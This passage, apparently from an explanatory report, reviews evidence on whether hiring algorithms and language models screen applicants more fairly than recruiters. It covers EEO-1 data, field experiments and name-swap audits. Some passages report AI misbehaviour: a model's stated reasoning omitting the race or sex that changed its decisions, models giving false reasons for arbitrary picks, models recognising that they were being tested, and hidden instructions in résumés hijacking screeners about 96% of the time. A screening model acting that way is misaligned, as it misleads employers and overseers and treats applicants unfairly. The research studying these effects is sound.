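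Andrea Lucas, the EEOC's chair, argued that the demographic reports may encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify their staff. Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the commission, said that ending the data collection would cripple the agency's ability to protect workers. The agency has used the data to set priorities and inform some investigations, according to Olson and Savage (2026), in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*. The deadline for public comments was 24 August, according to Morrissette (2026), in *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*. The proposal still needed final approval, and the agency does not seem to have issued a final rule by early December.

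Losing the EEO-1 would make it harder to spot a company that employs unusually few women or Black workers. But the form counts only employees, so it cannot show whether a tool rejected women at a higher rate than men. Comparing those rates requires records of every applicant's sex, and the Guidelines are one reason employers keep them. Some state laws may still require these records. Where employers stop keeping them, nobody can calculate an impact ratio, whether a program or a recruiter made the decisions.

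Some employers may already be examining their employment practices less closely. Labour economists told Bloomberg Government that fewer new clients had sought broad audits in recent years. One of them, Dubravka Tosic, found the plan to end the EEO-1 report ironic, because employers can also use its figures to defend themselves. White men who suspect that they lost jobs because of a diversity programme would lose evidence too. So would anyone trying to prove intent from a statistical pattern, which the Office of Legal Counsel still allows.

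## Whether screening tools choose more fairly than recruiters

A few studies have compared how fairly screening tools and recruiters choose among real applicants, with mixed results. At one American company, a model trained on past interviews would have cut the share of interviews going to Black and Hispanic applicants by more than half, while another model built from the same records would have more than doubled it.

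### The selective labels problem

The selective labels problem, which can distort a tool's training records, also makes it difficult to compare tools with recruiters. If a tool recommends a woman whom the recruiter rejected, nobody can check how she would have done in the job. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that the data for judging a new system come from the system researchers hope to improve.

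Researchers get misleading answers if they study only the people the employer hired, because the recruiter may already have rejected poor applicants whom the tool would have accepted. Counting every rejected applicant as a failure is also misleading, because it assumes that the recruiter was right to reject all of them.

The best-known way around the problem comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail in New York City by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and two computer scientists. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant may go home until the trial. If the judge says no, nobody learns whether the defendant would have come back to court. But some judges are stricter than others, and the courts assign cases to them more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants.

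Suppose that lenient judges release 80 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 70. The researchers know how all 80 behaved, so they can test an algorithm on them without guessing how a jailed defendant would have behaved. The algorithm picks the 10 riskiest of the 80 for jail, which leaves 70, the same number that the strict judges release. If fewer of those 70 miss their court dates than of the 70 the strict judges released, the algorithm is better than the strict judges at recognising risk.

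The algorithm did much better than the judges. The researchers estimated that the city could jail 42 per cent fewer people with no rise in crime, which in this study mainly meant failing to appear in court. Unlike the comparison of judges, this estimate involves releasing people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to predict their behaviour from that of released defendants with similar records. Kleinberg and colleagues later described the reduction as feasible "in principle". They expected Black and Hispanic people, who made up nine in ten jail inmates, to benefit most.

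Better predictions may help disadvantaged groups less in hiring than in decisions about whom to jail. A city with better predictions can jail fewer people of every race, but an employer with ten vacancies will usually hire ten people whichever method it uses. A more accurate hiring tool therefore helps some applicants at the expense of others, and accuracy alone does not determine which groups gain.

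### A personality test in 1,363 shops

Another approach is to compare workplaces before and after they adopt a tool. *Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (Autor and Scarborough, 2004) did this for an American retail chain with 1,363 shops. The final version is *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (2008). Until June 1999, applicants filled in a short paper form, and shop managers interviewed those they liked. Over the following year, the chain installed an electronic application system with a 100-question personality test that measured conscientiousness, agreeableness and extroversion.

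Managers received each applicant's score and a colour: green for the top half, yellow for the next quarter and red for the bottom quarter. They still interviewed applicants and decided whom to hire, but the chain strongly discouraged them from hiring red applicants, who made up fewer than 1 per cent of hires.

The shops adopted the test at different times, so the researchers could compare those that already had it with those that did not yet have it. The study used length of stay to measure productivity. Workers hired with the test stayed 10 to 12 per cent longer, and stays lengthened for workers of every race. The gain was modest in days because half of all jobs at the chain ended within 99 days. Black and Hispanic applicants scored significantly lower than white applicants, yet the racial mix of the people hired did not change.

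Minority applicants did worse on the test, but its use did not reduce minority hiring. Autor and Scarborough explain that a test can help managers tell individuals apart and can also change what managers believe about a group. If managers had thought both groups equally promising and the test had then shown a gap, hiring would have shifted towards white applicants. If the managers' own interviews had already produced a similar gap, the test would mainly have helped them choose better people within each group. The results fit the second explanation.

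The study suggests that the test was no more biased than the interviews managers had used before. It is weaker evidence that either the test or the interviews were fair, because both could have underrated minority applicants equally. Autor and Scarborough used a simulation to argue that both were probably unbiased, but their conclusion depends on the model's assumptions. The new system also asked applicants to authorise criminal background checks, so the test may not explain all of the improvement.

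The unchanged racial mix might not have protected the chain in court, because the Supreme Court rejected that kind of defence in Connecticut v. Teal.

### A résumé model for software engineers

The most direct way to address the selective labels problem is to interview people whom recruiters would have rejected. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports an experiment that did this at a large company hiring software engineers. The company had trained a model on four years of applications to predict who would receive a job offer. The model used applicants' education, their work history and the words on their résumés, including verbs such as "served" and "directed".

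The model scored about 40,000 applications and gave about 800 of them at least a 10 per cent chance of an offer. The company automatically offered interviews to a randomly chosen half of these 800. Recruiters reviewed the other half as usual, without knowing the model's scores. Neither the applicants nor the interviewers knew about the experiment.

Recruiters selected about 50 per cent of the applicants in their half. In the automatic half, about 80 per cent had interviews, and most of the rest had taken other jobs. The difference of 30 percentage points, or roughly 120 people, consists of applicants the model favoured but recruiters would have rejected.

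About 37 per cent of these extra candidates passed their interviews. They were 14 per cent more likely to receive an offer than candidates favoured by both the model and the recruiters, and 18 per cent more likely to accept one. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, enough to move an average programmer to between the 58th and 66th percentile. Interviewers rated the model's candidates higher for leadership and cultural fit, but not for general aptitude. The gains came from people recruiters often overlooked, including women, racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges, and applicants with no referral or previous experience.

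The productivity result is less secure than the interview result. It depends on only about 40 extra hires, if 37 per cent of 120 people received offers. The study also measures productivity by lines of code, which is crude even though colleagues reviewed the code for quality. Cowgill's draft is also unfinished, with some comparison figures left blank and only headings for the sections on differences between groups and the role of noise.

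A more important limitation is that the experiment used the model only to give applicants extra chances of an interview. Those it scored below 10 per cent still went to a recruiter, so nobody lost an interview because of the model. The effect on protected groups might be very different if an employer let the same model reject people.

Cowgill also found that a model's weights are a poor guide to whom it helps. A model can deduct points for inexperience and still help inexperienced applicants if recruiters penalise them more heavily. In this experiment, the effects were often the opposite of what the weights suggested. A lawyer who examined only the weights might blame the model for a disadvantage that it had reduced.

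### A model that seeks out unfamiliar applicants

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, compared two kinds of model using a large American company's records of 88,666 job applications. The applications were made between January 2016 and April 2019, for jobs in areas such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95 per cent of applicants based on their résumés, and about one interview in ten led to a hire. The researchers trained both models on interviews from 2016 and 2017. Each model then selected the same number of later applicants as the recruiters had.

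Both models start by predicting whether the company would hire an applicant after an interview. The conventional model simply picks the applicants with the highest predictions. The other adds an exploration bonus, which raises the scores of applicants unlike those in the records. It works rather like a diner who usually orders a favourite dish but sometimes tries a new one, in case it turns out to be better. The exploring model calculates its scores as follows:

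1. It predicts the applicant's chance of being hired from education, work history and other details.
2. It measures how far those details differ from the average in its training data. A difference counts for more if the data contain little variation on that point.
3. It multiplies this measure by 1.96 and adds the result to the prediction. The total is an optimistic estimate of the applicant's chances, near the top of the range that the data allow.
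4. It selects the applicants with the highest totals and adds their interview results to its training data. As a kind of applicant becomes more familiar, the bonus shrinks.

The score is p + 1.96 × √[(x − x̄)′V⁻¹(x − x̄)], where p is the predicted chance, x is the list of the applicant's details, x̄ is the average in the training data, and V measures how much those details have varied.

Suppose the only detail is whether someone has a theatre degree, and 50 of 1,000 past interviewees had one. The formula gives theatre graduates a bonus of 27 percentage points and everyone else 1 point. A theatre graduate with a predicted chance of 10 per cent would score 37, and an applicant without the degree whose predicted chance is 25 per cent would score 26. After interviews with 150 more theatre graduates, their bonus would fall to 13 points and everyone else's would rise to 3. If the theatre graduates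 had done no better than predicted, they would score 23, below the other applicant's 28. If they had done well, their predicted chance would have risen, and they would depend less on the bonus.

The two models chose very different groups of people:

| | All applicants | Recruiters' choices | Conventional model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic | 13% | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
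| Women | 34% | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Estimated share the company would hire | – | 10% | 32% | 27% |

The conventional model favoured the kinds of people who had succeeded at the company before. Black and Hispanic people made up 13 per cent of applicants but fewer than 5 per cent of hires, so the records contained few examples of successful Black and Hispanic applicants. The exploring model gave them slightly larger bonuses on average, partly because of their small numbers and partly because of other details correlated with race or ethnicity. A slightly larger bonus can make a big difference when a company interviews only one applicant in twenty. The Black and Hispanic share of the exploring model's choices did not clearly decline over the 16 months, which suggests that their interview results justified the bonus.

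The hire rates for the models are estimates, because the company never interviewed many of the applicants the models selected. For applicants who weren't interviewed, the researchers inferred the likely result from interviewed applicants with similar résumés. Among those interviewed, applicants with high model scores were more likely to get the job. Those who best fitted the recruiters' usual preferences did no better than the rest, and perhaps slightly worse.

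That inference would fail if recruiters could spot weaknesses that the data did not capture, so the researchers used the same kind of comparison as the bail study. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random. If recruiters were good at spotting such weaknesses, the company should have hired a larger share of the people whom strict recruiters let through, but it did not.

A more serious weakness is that the study mostly treats being hired as proof of quality, and the managers who made the hiring decisions may have been biased. Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had performance ratings. In small samples, the models' scores sometimes correlated with better ratings or promotions, while the recruiters' preferences did not, but this is weak evidence about how well people worked.

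The exploring model also used race, ethnicity and sex, which would expose an American employer to a claim of disparate treatment. When the researchers removed those variables, the Black and Hispanic share fell from 24 to 14 per cent, which was still higher than when recruiters chose and close to their share of applicants. White applicants' share fell from 33 to 23 per cent, while Asian applicants' share rose from 43 to 63 per cent.

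The original version might create a disparate impact of its own. It chose all other applicants combined at about half the rate of Black and Hispanic applicants, an impact ratio of 0.48. Li and colleagues also tested a conventional model with a quota that matched the racial mix of the applicants. The quota lowered the estimated hire rate to about 10 per cent, no better than the recruiters'. They attribute this to the quota requiring a fixed mix from every batch of 100 applicants, however strong or weak the candidates were.

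### Interviews by an AI voice agent

Software can also collect information about applicants and leave the hiring decision to people. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested whether an AI voice agent could replace human interviewers. They worked with a recruitment firm that was filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines (ERE, *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study*, 2025). The firm randomly assigned 67,056 applicants to a human interviewer, the AI agent or a choice between the two. The main results compare the 53,660 applicants in the first two groups (*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, 2026). Human recruiters evaluated every interview alongside a standardised test and decided whom to hire.

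The AI interviews led to 12 per cent more job offers, 18 per cent more applicants starting work and 17 per cent more still in the job after 30 days, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Professional recruiters had predicted worse results. Since the increases in starts and in 30-day retention are so close, the AI interviews seem to have put more people into jobs without making each of them more likely to stay.

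Jabarian and Henkel (2026) found no decline in productivity among the people hired. They attribute the improvement to consistency. Human interviewers vary in how they conduct the same interview. The AI's interviews were more structured but still responded to what each applicant said, and they drew out more useful information. Nearly four in five applicants who had a choice picked the AI, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. But technical problems disrupted about 7 per cent of the AI's interviews, and recruiters took about twice as long to review its notes.

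These are averages for all applicants, so they don't show whether any protected group gained. Consistent interviews could reduce the harm found in the 1974 Princeton experiment, where colder treatment made applicants perform worse. But an AI interviewer that has trouble understanding a particular accent or a stammer could repeat that mistake with thousands of people.

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on a more automated process. Applicants submit their answers online without meeting an interviewer, and AI assesses them. Software therefore does some of the judging that recruiters did in the Philippine experiment.

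### Why the results differ

The model in Cowgill's experiment helped overlooked applicants, while Li and colleagues' conventional model would have excluded many of them, even though both learned from the results of human decisions. Cowgill argues that bias does less damage to a model when recruiters are inconsistent. A biased recruiter who occasionally gives an unlikely candidate a chance, perhaps when in a good mood, leaves some evidence of how such candidates perform.

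Suppose a recruiter repeatedly chooses between an applicant from a famous university and one from a local college, and is biased in favour of the famous university. Its graduates pass 30 per cent of interviews, while the local college's pass 60 per cent. The employer's records count an application as successful only if it leads to an offer.

| Times the recruiter picks the local graduate, out of 100 | Offers to famous-university graduates | Offers to local graduates | Group that a model would favour |
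|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 | 6 | Famous university |
| 40 | 18 | 24 | Local college |

The recruiter is biased in both rows, but in the second the records contain enough successful local graduates to reverse the model's ranking. The turning point comes when the recruiter chooses local graduates one time in three. If local graduates passed 90 per cent of interviews, it would come at one time in four. This is why Cowgill expects models to correct biases against the strongest candidates most easily. He does not expect models to remove bias completely, because that would require records from recruiters who chose at random. Inconsistent selection also won't correct the bias if interviewers mark the same people down severely enough.

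Recruiters at the company that Li and colleagues studied may not have been inconsistent in ways a model could learn from. Some let through far more applicants than others, but strict and lenient recruiters seemed to rank applicants in much the same order. The conventional model also started with data on only 2,617 interviewed applicants, while the training data at Cowgill's company included several hundred thousand applications. Neither study tests whether these differences explain why the results differed, and the two companies were hiring for different jobs.

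How the builder treats rejected applicants in the training data may matter too, though the evidence conflicts. Li and colleagues left them out for both models. They cite Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth (2020), who showed that counting rejected applicants as failures tends to increase bias against racial minorities. The company Cowgill studied did count them as failures, and its model still found good candidates whom recruiters had missed.

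A model can also eliminate the inconsistency in recruiters' choices that it learned from. Once it makes every choice, the applicants it ranks low never reach an interview, and the employer stops learning about them. An exploration bonus deliberately gets some of them interviews. But Li and colleagues found no sign that any company used exploration in hiring, and as far as they could tell, most commercial tools were conventional. Most applicants have therefore probably encountered a different design from the one that helped Black and Hispanic applicants most.

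### Employers and applicants outside the studies

Researchers usually need a company's cooperation to run these studies, and a company whose tool rejects most women has little reason to cooperate. Amazon's failure became public through anonymous sources, not a study. Autor and Scarborough's data came from Unicru, the company that supplied the test, and Scarborough was affiliated with the firm that later bought Unicru. Their agreement with Unicru required only that their conclusions be factually accurate. In the Philippine experiment, the recruitment firm was testing its own AI agent. These connections do not invalidate the results, but the published studies probably over-represent tools that work well.

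Publication bias could skew the evidence further, because researchers and journals often prefer striking results to inconclusive ones. Jabarian and Henkel reduced this risk by writing down their plans in *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI* in March 2025, five months before the date on their paper. Such a plan makes it harder to select favourable outcomes afterwards, but it cannot reveal experiments that other employers refused to run or publish. There are so few studies that one or two hidden failures could change the overall conclusion.

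Older and disabled applicants are almost absent from this research. The retail chain's shop workers were mostly aged 18 to 30. Li and colleagues had data on race, ethnicity, sex and veteran status, but did not report results by age or disability. An exploration bonus might help someone with an unusual career, but it would not help a blind applicant who could not complete a timed test.

Most of the tools in these studies are also old by 2026 standards. The retail chain introduced its personality test in 1999, and the two résumé studies used statistical models trained on one employer's records. None of the experiments with reported results compares recruiters with a general-purpose language model that scores résumés. Researchers have tested such models mainly by changing the names on résumés. This can reveal bias in the model, but not whether the recruiter it replaced was more biased.

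## Racial and gender bias in language models that screen résumés

In correspondence studies with a model in the recruiter's place, most language models released since 2024 treat Black and white names about equally or slightly favour Black names, and many slightly favour women. The gaps are usually small, but they can grow, vanish or reverse when researchers change the instruction, the names or the type of model.

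### Running a correspondence study on a model

To test a model for bias, a researcher sends it the same fictitious application under two names and asks each time whether the applicant should advance. The two versions can be identical apart from the name because the model, unlike a recruiter, retains nothing from the first request when it processes the second.

Each answer from a language model takes seconds and costs very little. Kline and colleagues needed a year and a half to send 83,643 applications to employers, while Gao and colleagues collected more than 670,000 answers for the racial part of their study alone.

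Low costs also let researchers test every combination of an applicant's characteristics. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, did this at Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers. They varied skills, experience, daily rates, reputation, names and other details to create 10,800 profiles of software developers, then paired each profile with 16 project descriptions. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored all 172,800 combinations three times, in French. Average scores differed little between European and Arabic names, or between male and female names. But the model weighted qualifications differently across these groups, which researchers would miss if they tested only one level of qualification.

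### Fourteen models from 2023 to 2026

Gao and colleagues took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, from a mix of companies similar to the mix in Kline and colleagues' study, and created four pairs of fictional applicants for each. Both applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to offer the applicant a telephone interview. They tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs each.

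GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. It gave both applicants the same answer in the other 22,628 pairs. Those pairs affect both groups' callback rates equally, so they don't change the gap between them. The gap is therefore (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, about the same as Kline and colleagues found among large employers.

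McNemar's test uses the split pairs to check whether chance could explain such a gap. If names had no consistent effect, each split pair would be like a coin toss, and about 698 of the 1,396 would go each way. With b and c standing for the two counts, the test calculates:

(|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

For GPT-3.5-turbo, the result is 509² ÷ 1,396, or about 186. Chance alone would produce a result above 3.84 only one time in twenty. GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2026, had more split pairs (1,775), but they divided almost evenly, so the result is only 0.6.

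In the table below, positive gaps favour white or male applicants and negative gaps favour Black or female ones. A dagger marks a gap that chance could easily explain.

| Model | Only white name accepted | Only Black name accepted | Racial gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | −0.14† | +0.11† |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 428 | 467 | −0.16† | −0.53 |
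| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16† | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35† | −5.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 | −0.03† |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 786 | 881 | −0.40 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 404 | 571 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 543 | 792 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
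| GLM-5.1 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −0.84 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that clearly favoured white names and the only one that clearly favoured men. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names, although the results for Gemini and Grok are doubtful after correcting for the number of models tested. Ten of the 13 models tested for gender bias favoured women, based on 48,048 pairs for each model.

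Most of these gaps are far too small to breach the four-fifths rule. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku's gender gap. The model accepted only about a quarter of applicants, so a 5.8-point gap implies an impact ratio of roughly 0.79 for men. Title VII protects men and white applicants too, so a gap against them is also a legal risk.

Names can affect individual decisions even when the average gap is near zero. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers to the two applicants in 7 per cent of pairs, more often than GPT-3.5-turbo did. Some of those differences may be random, but others may reflect effects of particular names that cancel out across the sample.

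Gao and colleagues think that additional training caused the reversal. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to give answers they consider acceptable, and this may have overcorrected a bias learned from the original text. The explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it, and the claim that 2023 models favoured white names is based on one model.

### Two audits from 2024

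Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, found much stronger signs of bias against Black applicants. They studied three embedding models, which turn a text into a long list of numbers. A program then measures how closely the numbers for a résumé match those for a job description. Wilson and Caliskan put names on 554 real résumés, compared them with 571 job descriptions, and counted whose résumés were in the closest-matching tenth.

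White names had a significant advantage in 85.1 per cent of the tests and Black names in 8.6 per cent. Men had a significant advantage in 51.9 per cent and women in 11.1 per cent. White men did better than Black men in every test. These percentages show how often one group did significantly better, not how much better it did.

The racial result depended on how common the names were. Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that appear about 5.5 times as often in a large body of text as the Black men's names, to reflect the American population. When they used white names that were as rare as the Black names, Black names had the advantage in 51.9 per cent of tests and white names in 22.2 per cent. The models may have been responding partly to rarity rather than race, but that would still disadvantage Black applicants, whose names are rarer on average.

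*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, by Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, reported gaps in the other direction the same year. The researchers obtained 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, including résumés and transcripts of recorded interview answers. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes, by changing names, pronouns and other clues. Eight chatbot-style models rated the applicants from 1 to 5. The models generally gave moderately higher ratings to women than to men, and to Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants than to white ones.

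### Why the audits disagree

The type of model probably explains part of the difference. Two of Wilson and Caliskan's three embedding models were built directly on a model trained only to predict text, and the third was built on one of those two. All three were then trained further to match documents, but perhaps not to give fair answers. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues also suggest, in the published version of their study, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), that developers' attempts to correct bias may have caused the gaps in the study's results.

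This cannot explain why GPT-3.5 favoured white names in Gao and colleagues' study and minority applicants in Gaebler and colleagues'. Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no on a short invented profile, and told the model only the employer, job title, location and date of the advertisement. Gaebler and colleagues asked for a written summary and several ratings of a real application. But GPT-3.5 still favoured women and minority applicants when Gaebler and colleagues left out the summary or the interview transcripts, so neither alone explains the difference. The names, the jobs, the form of the answer or the exact version of GPT-3.5 might explain it. The 2024 audit also covered other models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so it casts doubt on any clear division between 2023 models and later ones.

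Another possibility is that a model judges people differently when it compares them side by side. In a study of charitable aid, models favoured minority claimants when rating them one at a time, but penalised some of them in rankings. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, then tested for this reversal in five more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They sent the models 40,726 requests for ratings, yes-or-no decisions or rankings in hiring, lending and emergency medical care.

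They found no reversal. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a clear effect of names, and the callback gap in hiring was 0.2 points, which chance could explain. For hiring, they could also rule out a ranking penalty as large as the largest one in the charity study. But the experiment used only 12 basic applications in each field, so it may have missed effects that arise with other kinds of applicants.

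Vohra and Ravikiran's study also exposed a weakness in side-by-side tests. When the applications were identical apart from the names, the models rated them as tied every time. Asked what the request was for, they usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. They did the same when the only difference was a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence of a hidden racial preference, but they leave researchers with nothing to measure. When the researchers also varied the applicants' qualifications, the models described the task as a fairness test only 2 per cent of the time.

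Small errors in a study's design can make a gap appear where none exists. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's own checks, new wording seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points. But the Black names in that sample happened to be on weaker applications, and the effect almost disappeared when the researchers compared names on the same applications.

Simply adding a name to a résumé can change its score. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one Gemini model rated an underqualified applicant lower with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with no name. A Claude model rated a well-qualified applicant higher with either a male or a female name than with no name. An audit that compares only named résumés would not detect these effects.

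### Adding details about the employer

Most name tests use simpler instructions than an employer would write. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés with different names and an explicit instruction not to discriminate. With a simple description of the task, the gaps between groups were close to zero. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests, they also told the model to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates.

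Interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black applicants over white ones and women over men. When the prompt included details about Meta, the racial gap for Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Removing the phrases from Meta's careers page that praise diversity made little difference.

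The gaps were hard to predict. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but it returned when the models were told to select only the top 10 per cent. Karvonen and Marks also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex, and its written reasoning never mentioned either. An employer who checks only the stated reasons for a rejection could therefore miss discrimination.

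Karvonen and Marks also developed a way to suppress the gap inside a model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged these lists for texts about Black people and for texts about white people. The difference between the averages gives a direction that corresponds to race. At each layer, the method then moves every new list to the midpoint along that direction:

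v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original list, u is the direction, v·u is the list's position along it, and b is the midpoint. If texts about the two groups average 3 and −1 on this scale, the midpoint is 1. Applications at 2.5 and −0.5 both move to 1, and the rest of the information in each list stays the same. Karvonen and Marks did the same for sex.

This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1. It also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model. It requires access to a model's internal numbers, so an employer can apply it only to models it can download. Karvonen and Marks tested only Black and white applicants and two sexes, and mostly left out detailed job descriptions.

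### Whether models recognise the better applicant

A model could treat every group equally and still choose less qualified applicants. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested nine models on pairs of résumés in which one applicant was better qualified. They took real job descriptions, used two language models to write résumés that met the requirements, then added or removed one, two or three qualifications. The models could choose either applicant or declare a tie.

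When the résumés differed by three qualifications, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better applicant 99 per cent of the time and GPT-5 at least 98 per cent. When they differed by only one, Claude Sonnet 4's rate fell to between 87 and 93 per cent, depending on which model had written the résumés, and GPT-5's to between 83 and 90 per cent. GPT-4o-mini's rate was 50 to 59 per cent. In most errors, the model wrongly called a tie rather than choosing the weaker applicant. On real résumés from an online forum, accuracy fell by a further 9 percentage points on average.

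When applicants were equally qualified, most models sometimes picked one instead of declaring a tie, and some justified the choice with false reasons, such as better formatting. When Castleman and colleagues did not allow ties, the models tended to choose white men least often, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups.

These tests measure whether a model detects the qualifications an employer asked for, not whether applicants with high scores do the job better.

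A later study, *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), shows how much the form of the question matters. It tested four downloadable models on 210 invented résumés for 14 kinds of job in India. Scores from 0 to 100 reflected changes in qualifications better than yes-or-no answers did. When the researchers removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, the average score MiniMax-M3 gave it fell from 72 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the applicant every time. When the researchers asked about each qualification separately, the models' detection rates for missing requirements ranged from 26 to 87 per cent.

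The scores were not comparable between models. The pass mark that best matched a model's own yes-or-no decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3 but 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An employer that switches models and keeps its old pass mark could reject many more people without meaning to.

Roy and colleagues found no overall effect of surnames associated with disadvantaged castes, though a few individual scores differed sharply. One model gave a weakened software résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar, whose surname is in the disadvantaged group, and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. Other examples went the opposite way, and the researchers looked for all of these examples after seeing the results, so they are not evidence of caste bias in general.

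### Order, hidden instructions and writing style

When a model compares applicants, the order of their résumés can affect its choice. All four models that Roy and colleagues tested chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. Two of them chose it less than half the time when it came first. In lists of four, the strongest applicant did best when listed last. Vohra and Ravikiran found a small advantage for the applicant listed first, about as large as any effect of names they measured. An employer can reduce the problem by submitting the résumés several times in different orders. Otherwise, even an alphabetical list could disadvantage an ethnic group whose surnames cluster in one part of the alphabet.

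Applicants can also try to manipulate a model by hiding instructions in their résumés. These instructions worked about 96 per cent of the time in Roy and colleagues' least protected set-up. Clear rules about who may give instructions, and formatting that marked the résumé as evidence only, cut this to below 6 per cent.

A more common advantage may come from writing a résumé with the same language model that screens it. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) collected 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became widespread. They had several models rewrite the résumés, then asked each model to compare its own versions with the originals. After accounting for differences in quality, the bias in favour of the model's own text ranged from 67 to 82 per cent across the major models. Preferences between different models' versions were less consistent.

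Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Applicants who wrote their résumés with the same model the employer used were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. The largest differences were in business fields such as sales and accounting. Telling the model to ignore who or what had written a résumé, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, cut the bias by 17 to 63 per cent.

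This is not discrimination in the legal sense, because people who write their own résumés are not a protected group. It could still have a disparate impact if, for instance, older applicants used chatbots less. The simulations compared ways of writing a résumé, so they do not show whether any protected group would be disadvantaged.

### What name tests miss

A test that changes only the name can miss a model's use of proxies for race and sex. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the teaching applications, but the models could still infer race and sex accurately, and each group's selection rate changed little. Wilson and Caliskan cite research showing that women more often use words such as "cared" and "volunteered" on résumés, while men more often use "repaired" and "competed".

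Colleges can also reveal race. Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and added membership of an alumni network at one of four universities. Adding details about Meta to the prompt made the models favour applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Derek Mobley attended Morehouse, but these results do little to explain his rejections, because the study tested different software and found a preference for Black applicants.

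Age and disability receive much less attention than race and sex. Gao and colleagues gave both applicants in each pair the same age, and Karvonen and Marks tested neither trait. Wilson and Caliskan describe an earlier experiment in which ChatGPT ranked résumés mentioning a disability-related award first in only 25 per cent of cases. Yashwant and colleagues tested both traits, but in an embedding model rather than a chatbot. One of their borderline warnings concerned the neutral résumés, which suggests that some of these warnings reflect the ranking method rather than the treatment of a group.

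Few of these audits examined a product that employers buy. A vendor may add its own instructions, remove names, extract skills before the model receives the résumé, or combine the model's score with other rules. Any of these steps could reduce or create a gap. Roy and colleagues therefore recommend testing the complete system, including the model, the instructions and the pass mark, for the particular job.

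## What recruiters do with a tool's recommendation

Even a test of the complete software does not show how recruiters use its output. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) cites a survey in which 80 per cent of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. Researchers have found that reviewers sometimes copy biased recommendations, and sometimes override recommendations more readily for some groups than for others. There is little evidence that reviewers reliably correct a tool's mistakes, although employers and lawmakers often assume that they will.

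### Managers who overruled a job test

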